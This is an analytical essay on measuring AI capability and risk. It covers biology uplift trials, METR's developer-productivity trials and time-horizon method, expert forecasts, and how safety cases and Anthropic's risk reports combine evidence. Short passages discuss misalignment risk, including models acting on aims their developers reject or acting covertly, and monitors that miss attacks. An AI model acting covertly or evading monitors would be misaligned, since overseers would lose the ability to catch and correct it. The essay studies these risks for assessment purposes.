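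The raw ratio is below 1 and the modelled one is above 1 because the model pools evidence from all five tasks. The raw ratio of 0.79 is based on only nine people who completed all three core tasks. The model also uses tasks at which many more people succeeded, and people with AI did better at four of the five. In cell culture, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it. Even for completing the three core tasks, the model gives a ratio of 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The 1.42 is a modelled estimate for an imagined task, and quoting it as the result of the trial would treat it as a measurement. But the main result doesn't show that AI is useless in a laboratory. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes, more carefully, that the data give some confidence that there was no large effect.

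That conclusion applies to novices using mid-2025 AI models. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, notes that companies launched four new frontier models during the trial. The author adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

### From a proxy score to a real attack

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that anyone who claims AI increases biological risk needs a sound account of how it would do so and a robust way to test that account. So far, trials have tested only the early steps.

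| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI improves people's plans and answers | Several trials, some of them with groups of about ten |
| Better plans and answers lead to better laboratory work | One large trial, with no clear effect on the main result |
| Success at separate tasks leads to success at a whole project | No trial: Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials |
| People who want to cause harm try, persist and get past safeguards | No trial: Anthropic and Active Site removed the safeguards |
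| An attack causes an epidemic | Expert judgement |

A rubric score doesn't measure the probability of success. Every participant in Anthropic's trial made critical errors. If one such error is enough to stop an attack, the chance of success was zero in both groups, even though one group's average score was 2.5 times the other's. Anthropic says it isn't sure how uplift in an evaluation translates into the real world, and that its best estimates rely on a probabilistic model.

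A ratio may also change from one step to the next. Suppose AI makes people 2.5 times as likely to produce a workable plan. The number who complete the project rises by the same factor only if the people who needed AI for the plan are as good at the remaining steps as the people who didn't. They are probably worse, which would lower the ratio, but AI may also help with the remaining steps, which would raise it.

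### Experts' estimates of epidemic risk

Researchers have asked experts about the steps that lack data. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives the experts' median estimate as 0.3%, rising to 1.5% assuming that LLMs reach several levels of ability, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

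An increase from 0.3% to 1.5% a year is fivefold, or about one more such epidemic every 83 years. Both figures are elicited probabilities, and it would take centuries of counting epidemics to tell them apart. The claim that "AI makes epidemics five times more likely" also omits the condition attached to the estimate.

The Active Site trial gave researchers a rare chance to check expert judgement about one of the steps. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%.

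The same people estimated the risk of a large outbreak caused by humans in 2028, defined this time as at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. That group's median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

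Parry and colleagues also asked what respondents would think if a future trial found success rates of 5% without AI and 25% with it. The median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. In these forecasters' judgement, a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would slightly more than double the risk in the world. This is one of the few explicit estimates of how laboratory uplift relates to outbreak risk, and it is far from proportional. But nobody has been able to test it, and the actual trial had just shown that the same group expected too much from AI at the one step where the answer became known.

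### Developers who felt faster

Researchers who study software development can time people at their real work, so they don't need a proxy task. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial from early 2025 in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI.

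| Effect of AI on the time a task takes | Change |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Recorded times | 19% more |

The 95% interval for the recorded effect ran from 2% to 39% more time. Outside experts' forecasts were less accurate than the developers'. Economists predicted 39% less time, and machine learning specialists predicted 38% less.

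The recorded times also came from the developers, who logged how long each task took. Becker and colleagues checked these logs against screen recordings. For the tasks with recordings, the logs showed a 24% slowdown and the recordings showed 25%. So the developers could report quite accurately how long a task had taken, but they were wrong about how long it would have taken without AI, which nobody can observe for a single task.

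The 19% slowdown also depends on a model. A simple comparison of average times gives 34%. The researchers adjusted for difficulty because, by chance, the tasks done with AI were ones the developers had expected to take slightly longer.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since they describe the tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

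METR considers these figures unreliable, mostly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to join because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others.

If developers hold back the tasks where AI helps most, a trial can miss the savings entirely. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves nothing on five of them and nine hours on each of the others, so it cuts the total from 100 hours to 55. If the developer submits only the first five, to avoid doing any of the others by hand, the trial will find no effect. Random assignment can't correct this, because it happens after the developer has chosen what to submit. METR therefore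 thinks the true savings are probably larger than its estimates.

In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) warned about posts that presented the update as evidence of an "18% productivity boost". The 18% applied only to the ten returning developers, and its interval included a slowdown. It was also a reduction in time per task, which is equivalent to getting about 22% more done per hour.

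The first trial is a good reason to be wary of self-reported gains, such as the 50% productivity boost that Anthropic's engineers reported in a late-2025 survey described by O'Reilly. But it covered only 16 developers using older tools, so it doesn't justify subtracting 39 percentage points from every such figure. People's impressions can also become more accurate with experience. In the Active Site trial, the novices who used AI rated its help lower in week eight than in week two, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

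Timing tasks has also become harder. Some developers in METR's second trial worked on something else while an AI agent did a task, or ran several agents at once, and found it difficult to say how long each task had taken. Researchers who time such work first have to decide whether to count the hours a person spends on a task or the hours until it is finished.

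## Time horizons and the forecasts built on them

Human working time is also the unit of the best-known measure of AI progress. An AI system's *time horizon* is how long a task takes a skilled person when a fitted curve predicts that the system will succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. If a system has a 50% horizon of one hour, the curve predicts that it will complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because scores on existing tests were hard to relate to real work.

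METR plots these horizons against the systems' release dates, and they rise roughly exponentially. Commentators have compared the chart to Moore's law and to the Keeling Curve, the long record of carbon dioxide in the air. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) object in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that those two charts show directly measured physical quantities, whereas a time horizon is a statistical estimate.

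### Tasks, times and scores

The current version of the method, Time Horizon 1.1, uses 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. Most involve software, and they range from looking up a fact to training a classifier. The shortest take a person about a second, and the longest take between 20 and 30 hours.

To find out how long a task takes, METR times engineers who attempt it, typically about four per task. It discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest, so times of one, two and four hours give two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate. In a March 2026 analysis for METR, Alexander Barry calculated that 80% of single timings are within about a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four. A task estimated at eight hours could therefore take two hours or 32.

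Each AI system then attempts each task, usually eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. How long the system takes doesn't matter. METR fits a curve to the results:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is 50%. METR chooses the *h* and β that make the system's actual passes and fails most likely. Solving the equation for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate:

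horizon at *p* = *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

So a time horizon combines counts (the passes), timings, expert judgement and an assumption about the shape of the curve.

### Claude Opus 4.6 as an example

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's fit gives a 50% horizon of 719 minutes, or just under 12 hours, and implies an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. At 80%, 1/*p* − 1 is 1/4, so 70 = 719 × (1/4)^(1/β). This gives β = ln 4/ln(719/70), or about 0.60. With the same 50% horizon and a β of 0.9, the 80% horizon would be about 154 minutes.

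| Human time for the task | Predicted success, β = 0.60 | Predicted success, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 70 minutes | 80% | 89% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 59% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% | 25% |

Two systems with the same headline time horizon can therefore fail at very different rates on tasks of about an hour, and someone who wants to hand over such tasks needs to know those rates.

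Better results on short tasks can also lower a model's estimated 50% horizon. Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, which it had not actually done. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. This happened because the fitting procedure heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. When the model fails a task to which the curve gave a 99.9% chance of success, the penalty is ln 1000, or about 6.9, ten times the penalty for a failure on a task to which it gave 50%. A few failures on very easy tasks are therefore enough to flatten the whole curve. Since there are no tasks over 30 hours to constrain its other end, the flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

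### How much the analysis matters

Until March 2026, METR's calculation mistakenly included *regularisation* (here, a penalty on large values of β) strong enough to make all the curves too flat. Removing it reduced the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. Barry then tried other choices that seemed about as reasonable as METR's own.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| With the mistaken penalty | 14 h 30 min |
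| Corrected | 11 h 59 min |
| Same β for every AI system | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Without the public tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Without the public tasks, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The version with the same β for every system predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the others Barry tried. Across all the alternative curves, the 50% horizons of recent systems fell by up to 35% and the 80% horizons rose by up to 100%.

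Anyone can look up the 34 public tasks, so they might have been in a system's training data. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Most of the difference comes from a handful of machine learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 passed four of these 86% to 100% of the time, while its predecessor passed the same four 0% to 50% of the time. Barry suspects that the fall of almost five hours mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

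Noise in the human times matters because the longest tasks on a noisy list tend to be ones whose length METR has overestimated. To adjust for this, Barry added extra noise to the data, saw how the horizon changed, and extrapolated backwards to zero noise. The method is rough, and Barry could not rule out any reduction in the horizon between zero and 60%.

All of these figures come from the same system's attempts at METR's tasks, and only the analysis differs. They all lie within METR's 95% interval, which Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives as 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is more than twice the length of any task in the suite, so it comes from the shape of the fitted curve. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally and also gives a simpler result. Of 19 tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at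 least some of the time and four reliably. These counts don't depend on the curve, but the task lengths are still often experts' estimates.

### Common misreadings

Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original paper, published a list of misreadings of time horizons through METR in January 2026. One is that a horizon is how long an AI system can work on its own. A horizon refers to the human labour that the system can replace, and systems usually finish much faster than people do.

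Kwa also thinks people overstate the precision of the numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 led at the time, with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and saw little point in asking whether a new system was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and programming, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. A five-hour horizon in programming would therefore correspond to three to eight minutes of this screen-based work. On one set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price, which should roughly track the hours it takes, and whether OpenAI's model succeeded.

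People can't necessarily delegate every task shorter than 12 hours to a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, because some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. The formula gives Opus 4.6 a 98% horizon of about one minute, but that estimate is unreliable too. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in *each* range of lengths, which is more than METR has in total.

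Doubling an AI system's time horizon doesn't double the work that people can automate with it. The system may need help half as often, but its failures may be more complicated. To estimate uplift from a time horizon, researchers would also have to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting and checking the output. METR's trials with developers were meant to supply this kind of data.

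### Why the doubling time is sturdier

Kwa is more confident in the long-run trend, in which horizons doubled every six to seven months, than in any system's horizon. This is reasonable, because if all the human times are too long by the same factor, all the horizons are too long by that factor, but the doubling time doesn't change. Even a tenfold error equals only about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10), so with a doubling time of seven months, it would move the date at which systems reach a given horizon by about two years.

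METR publishes its code and raw data on the results page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so others can check the calculation. In November, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) redid it in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons changed more, rising by 28% to 47% when people's failed attempts were taken into account. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two engineers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

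Nguyen and Fithian tested a different assumption, that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its human time. They fitted a flexible curve instead and found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that every measure of AI capability has this problem, because none has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement.

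Nguyen and Fithian estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates match METR's horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996), better than their own improved horizons do. So METR's chart may track ability at this set of tasks better than it tracks the length of task a system can do. They don't dispute the exponential trend, and the match supports its shape. But they didn't test the doubling time, and the match can't confirm one in months because the rescaling takes its units from METR's horizons.

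The doubling time also depends on the years used to estimate it. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Over three years, horizons grow about 37-fold with a doubling time of 210 days and about 280-fold with one of 135 days. After METR added longer tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* calculated tenfold growth per year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

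An error that is the same for all tasks doesn't affect the trend, but one that grows with task length does. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a consistent error in the experts' estimates could distort how much progress appears to have sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave harder tasks to better engineers, which the public data can't confirm or rule out. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

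### Open-ended tasks and real work

METR's latest results came out on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities, in the rest of its title, as "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Progress is still exponential on some tasks, particularly those that a program can check, but AI systems are weaker where success is a matter of judgement.

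For one of the new tasks, AI systems designed tests of other AI systems. METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, although recent systems such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Another task was to score philosophical arguments, which the systems did worse than people. Ratings like these show improvement, but they don't yield a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

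The kind of task measured matters for forecasts because developers can train AI systems most easily on work that a program can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all mostly about programming and mathematics, and warned that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to quantify the gap. Naam extrapolates METR's chart to an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026 and finds that this is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate for work inside the company, which implies that OpenAI's estimate is about 12 minutes. Neither horizon is a direct measurement. Naam got the 26.7 hours by converting scores on an index that combines many benchmarks.

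Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If 15% are impossible whatever their length, Opus 4.6 has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% of all tasks. Assuming it follows the curve above on the possible tasks, its 80% horizon falls from 70 minutes to seven. If 19% are impossible, it falls to about half a minute. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive, falling from 12 hours to between six and seven if 15% are impossible. We can therefore learn little about AI from the factor of 133 unless we know how many of OpenAI's tasks were feasible. But there probably is a real gap, since METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified and much office work is neither.

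### From a trend to a date

In January 2026, Cotra forecast what the longest time horizon would be at the end of the year. The best system had a horizon of about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 because progress seemed to have sped up recently. By March, after Opus 4.6, Cotra considered 24 hours much too low and guessed more than 100, but doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure such a horizon.

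A forecaster who extends the trend in time horizons has to assume that growth will keep the same form, and the data can't show whether it will. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable models to METR's data. The models fit about equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differ widely.

The time horizon could grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. One argument for this, which Kwa considers good, is that an AI system that could do everything people can would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. Suppose the next doubling takes six months and each later one takes *g* times as long as the one before it. Then *n* doublings take 6(1 − *gⁿ*)/(1 − *g*) months. The table shows how long ten doublings would take, which would raise the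 horizon from 12 hours to about six years of full-time work.

| Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 10% longer (*g* = 1.1) | 8 years |
| The same (*g* = 1) | 5 years |
| 10% shorter (*g* = 0.9) | 3 years 3 months |
| 20% shorter (*g* = 0.8) | 2 years 3 months |

Suppose the first doubling of the time horizon takes 6 months and each later one takes *g* times as long as the one before. If *g* is below 1, even infinitely many doublings take only 6/(1 − *g*) months, which is two and a half years for *g* = 0.8. We can't tell from a few past doublings with wide error bars whether *g* is 0.9 or 1.

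The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has a much more detailed model with a similar weakness. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group as calling METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. According to Kwa, changing a single parameter in the group's model, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", can move the forecast arrival of the first "Automated Coder" between 2028 and 2050. There is little data for estimating this parameter, so the date within that range depends largely on the judgement of whoever chooses its value.

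The meaning of a very long horizon is also unclear. Kwa asks whether a system with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone, or only with the feedback a manager would give a human employee. METR's suite doesn't test this, because none of its tasks involve interacting with a person. Cotra points out that most projects that take years are collections of shorter tasks, so AI systems that could reliably do 80-hour tasks and divide up the work might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra expects that this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months.

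### The AI Futures Project's latest forecast

The group's newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), relies less on time horizons than on an estimate of *AI R&D acceleration*, which is how much faster a developer's AI capabilities improve than they did in an earlier period. All the forecasters now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development much. At that point a company would rather have only its automated researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%. These milestones differ from the Automated Coder, so the new dates can't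 be compared directly with Kwa's range.

The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI, which is about 2 to the power of 0.8.

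Outsiders can't check the first step. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers, and METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and described what was missing, but readers still have to trust its judgement about what it saw.

Lifland and colleagues then predicted the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

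| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Their existing model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its R&D it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

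The four dates are fairly close together, but this is weaker confirmation than it would be if the methods were independent. The first two use METR's estimate, the third uses figures from the company that METR assessed, and the last uses self-reports, which were far too high in METR's first trial with developers.

Another problem with the February date is that even the most aggressive version of the model, less than three months old, had put the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November at under 4%. Keeping only the runs that match that speed-up is sensible if the model is sound and something unlikely happened, but if the model is wrong, those runs may also be wrong about 2027. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no strong conclusion.

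The result also depends on where the true value falls in METR's range. At the low end of 1.3 times, the same conversion gives a speed-up due to AI of about 1.2 times. In one version of their calculation, Lifland and colleagues assume that Anthropic had already reached that level in May.

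## How a safety case reduces mixed evidence to one statement of risk

Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate to forecast a date. AI developers use similar evidence to decide whether the risk from their present models is low enough to go on building and using them. Some present their reasoning in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has a main claim, smaller claims that together should establish it, and evidence for each smaller claim.

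Suppose a developer wants to show that a new model won't help criminals much with cyberattacks. It might claim that:

1. it has identified the main ways in which criminals could use the model;
2. its tests cover the skills that those uses require;
3. the testers got the model to do its best;
4. the scores are below the level at which the model would be a real help;
5. nothing since the tests, such as a new software tool, has made the model more capable.

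These claims rest on very different kinds of evidence. For claim 4, the developer compares the number of problems solved with a threshold that somebody chose. Claim 1 depends on the imagination of whoever wrote the list.

### Combining confidence

If the developer is 95% confident in each of the five claims and they are independent, its confidence that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If they aren't independent, the figure can be anywhere from 75% to 95%. It is 75% if no two claims are ever false together, because their 5% chances of being false then add up to 25%. It is 95% if all five are false in exactly the same circumstances, because there is then only one 5% chance of failure.

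| Claims, each held at 95% | All true, if independent | All true, with any dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 75% to 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 50% to 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 0% to 95% |

To be 95% confident in five independent claims together, the developer would need to be about 99% confident in each.

Claims in a real safety case usually depend on one another. A developer that knows little about how criminals work may overlook some uses and misjudge the skills needed for others, so claims 1 and 2 tend to fail together. This makes the probability that all five claims are true higher than 77%. But dependence increases risk where one safeguard is meant to catch what another misses. Two monitors that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if they miss the same attacks.

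The 77% is confidence in the argument, and the model may be safe even if the argument fails. To turn that confidence into an estimate of risk, the developer has to estimate the risk both if the argument holds and if it fails. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is one in 10,000 if all five claims are true and 2% if any is false. The overall chance is then 0.77 × 0.0001 + 0.23 × 0.02, or just under 0.5%. Nearly all of this comes from the case in which the argument fails, and the safety case usually contains the least evidence about that case.

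*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends a method called Assurance 2.0, in which people search systematically, with help from outsiders, for *defeaters*, or reasons why a claim might be false. The paper also covers how to assign probabilities to the lowest-level claims and use them to estimate the probability of the top claim. It acknowledges that credible numbers are very difficult to get, and that no standard guidelines were known for how AI developers should assess their confidence.

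Developers often combine words instead of numbers. In August 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk from *misalignment*, roughly a model acting on aims its developers would reject, was low. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company divided the risk into three kinds and treated each as the product of the probability that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that nobody prevents. But many of the ratings were phrases such as "low" and "somewhat likely", which can't be multiplied. Anthropic's claims implied that the risk from the routes it had considered was "very low", and it raised this to "low" because it was uncertain. Erring upward is sensible, but a reader can't tell whether the change represents a factor of two or a thousand. Anthropic also claimed that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and acknowledged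 that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

### Models that multiply experts' estimates

A quantitative risk model expresses risk in numbers instead of words. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts with a set of attack scenarios and estimates the risk of each without AI, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. It then estimates how the factors in each scenario change with AI, using scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking skill, as indicators. Some of the estimates come from people and some from LLMs.

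The estimates go into a *Bayesian network*, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which, with probabilities attached. A computer draws a value for each input from the range the estimators gave, calculates the total harm, and repeats this many times. The spread of the totals gives the model's output interval.

A simplified example shows how much that interval depends on the assumptions. Suppose experts give these estimates for one kind of attack, with 90% ranges in brackets:

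- attempts per year: 20 (5 to 80);
- chance that an attempt succeeds: 5% (1.25% to 20%);
- damage per success: $10 million ($2.5 million to $40 million).

Multiplying the central estimates gives $10 million a year. If each input follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the results are:

| How the inputs vary | 90% interval for yearly damage | Average yearly damage |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | $0.9 million to $110 million | $29 million |
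| All high or all low together | $0.16 million to $640 million | $240 million |

Both rows use the same expert answers. The three inputs might vary together if, for instance, the same few people supplied them all and were generally pessimistic. The averages are also far above the central figure of $10 million because a few very bad draws raise them, so a reported "expected harm" depends mostly on the upper ends of the experts' ranges.

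Drawing more samples makes the calculation more precise but doesn't improve the inputs. The interval also leaves out attacks the modellers didn't think of, arrows they drew wrongly, and errors all the experts share. For example, the virologists' median forecast of novices' success without AI in the Active Site trial was about 4.5 times too high, and multiplying it by other factors would have made the product too high by the same ratio. Agreement between people and LLMs would be only weak evidence against such an error, since LLMs learn from what people have written.

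*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) treats elicited probabilities as degrees of belief that modellers should update when new evaluations come in, and warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, widely publicised failure. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) acknowledges that the first models must rely heavily on experts because many AI risks have no precedent. It expresses the hope that uplift studies and other tests will later replace some of the expert judgement.

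Such models can be useful even when nobody trusts the total. They can show which step limits attackers, and therefore which ability is most worth testing. Relative results can also be more reliable than absolute ones. If AI doubles the chance of success in the example and changes nothing else, yearly damage doubles, even if the estimated number of attempts is wrong.

### Anthropic's report of February 2026

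Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rates four kinds of catastrophic risk. One is that AI could automate research and development (R&D) and speed up technical fields enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or cause greater harm if the AI has dangerous goals. Anthropic rated this risk "very low", arguing that its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was not close to fully automating the work needed for R&D in key fields. Anthropic used AI research, the field it knows best, as an early proxy for the others.

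| Evidence | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|
| 45 hard software problems | 21.24 solved on average | Count |
| First internal set of AI research tasks | At or near the top score on most | Scores with little room left to rise |
| Second internal set | 0.613, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out entry-level ability | Score against a threshold that the test's designer chose |
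| Survey of 16 technical staff | None thought the model met the threshold | Judgement |
| Rate at which models improve | Roughly steady, with low confidence | Modelled estimate |

The model had passed the threshold on the second set of tasks, so those tasks could no longer rule out that it matched an entry-level researcher. Most other tests of this kind had also stopped being informative. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic therefore relied primarily on the survey. Anthropic wrote that the model's limits were enough to consider the risk "low for the time being", but its overall assessment was the stronger "very low".

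In the survey, Anthropic asked staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covers both a 40% chance and a one-in-a-million chance. The reported result would have been the same if all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, so the survey couldn't establish that the risk was very low.

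Five of the 16 had first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of these conversations. Contacting only the people whose answers implied a higher risk can move the result only toward lower risk. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one of the five as saying the model fell short, though that person never directly said so. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people thought the chance was below 50% and one had not answered.

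Staff could see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model needed a stricter category of safeguards, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR thought this framing could have lowered the answers. It suggested neutral wording, more respondents and an answer option for a chance below 1%. METR already doubted what people say about AI's effect on their work because of its own trial with software developers.

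METR also objected to the argument itself. AI could run all the experiments, write all the code and analyse all the results while people still chose the direction of research. That would not be full automation, but it could greatly accelerate progress, which would create much of the danger Anthropic was trying to rule out.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | Did METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
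| Opus 4.6 can't fully automate R&D in key fields and isn't very close | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated R&D is very low | Significant issues | Yes |

METR could accept the report's final claim, that the risk was very low, while doubting the step that led to it, because it had other evidence. It had tested the model itself, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had seen only the report's evidence. Some of the evidence that persuaded it didn't exist when Anthropic wrote the report. So the rating seems to have been right, but for reasons Anthropic had not given. It would be misleading to report only that METR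 agreed the risk was very low, or only that it found the report's evidence inadequate.

### A factor of two

Since July 2026, Anthropic's safety policy has included a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a company at this threshold as improving its models at twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI rather than more computing power or other inputs.

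In its second risk report, published in August, Anthropic placed itself below that threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarises the company's position as being that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR also read a private version of the report. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

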